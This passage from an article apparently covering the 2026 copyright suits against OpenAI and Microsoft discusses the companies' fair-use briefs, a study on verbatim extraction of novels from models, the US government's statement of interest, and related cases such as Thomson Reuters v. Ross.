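In its *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026), Microsoft treats memorization as a side issue. It argues that the aim of training is to produce new text, that arguments about memorization do not make that aim less transformative, and that neither training nor the products built on it replace books. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) includes a section on how the company prevents regurgitation, which suggests that OpenAI expects the strength of its safeguards to matter.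 The companies' public position on training has not changed since the study appeared. *AIs can generate near-verbatim copies of novels from training data*, a February 2026 news report on the study, describes the industry's claim that its technology turns books into something meaningfully new.

The authors suing OpenAI and Microsoft do not depend on extraction to prove copying. In their brief, published by the Authors Guild (2026), they argue that the companies copied the books when they first downloaded them and again during training. Those copies exist whether or not a model can reproduce any of the text. Extraction matters more to whether fair use excuses the copying, and to separate claims about the models' replies.

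The US government has sided with the companies on training. The United States (2026) warned in a statement of interest that misunderstanding fair use could hold back creative and scientific progress. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the government wants courts to judge training separately from the text that reaches the public. Sag broadly agrees with the statement, though not with all of it. If Judge Stein adopts this approach, an extraction result would be weak evidence against training but could still support a claim over a chatbot's replies.

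A chatbot's reply can infringe copyright without copying a work exactly. The legal test is substantial similarity, and in 2025 the New York court let authors proceed with claims that some of the models' output was too similar to their works. George R. R. Martin is one of the authors suing OpenAI. GPT-4.1 rewrote a scene from *A Game of Thrones*, and although the study did not count this as extraction, it could help Martin's case more than the model's score on the book.

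The study has had little visible effect on the litigation so far. Neither Microsoft's list of authorities nor Sag's includes it, although Sag cites the related study of open-weight models in the section on realistic conditions. These lists do not cover everything in the expert reports, and parts of the court record are sealed, so a party may have used the study elsewhere.

Other courts may rule first on related questions. A federal appeals court decided *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* on 29 September 2026, but that case concerned a legal research platform and a publisher's summaries of court decisions, not a chatbot that can reproduce novels. A California court scheduled a summary judgment hearing in *In re Mosaic LLM* for 30 October. The Association of American Publishers (2026) and two other trade groups asked to file a brief against the defendants in that case. The motions in the OpenAI cases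 were still pending when Sag submitted his brief on 29 October.
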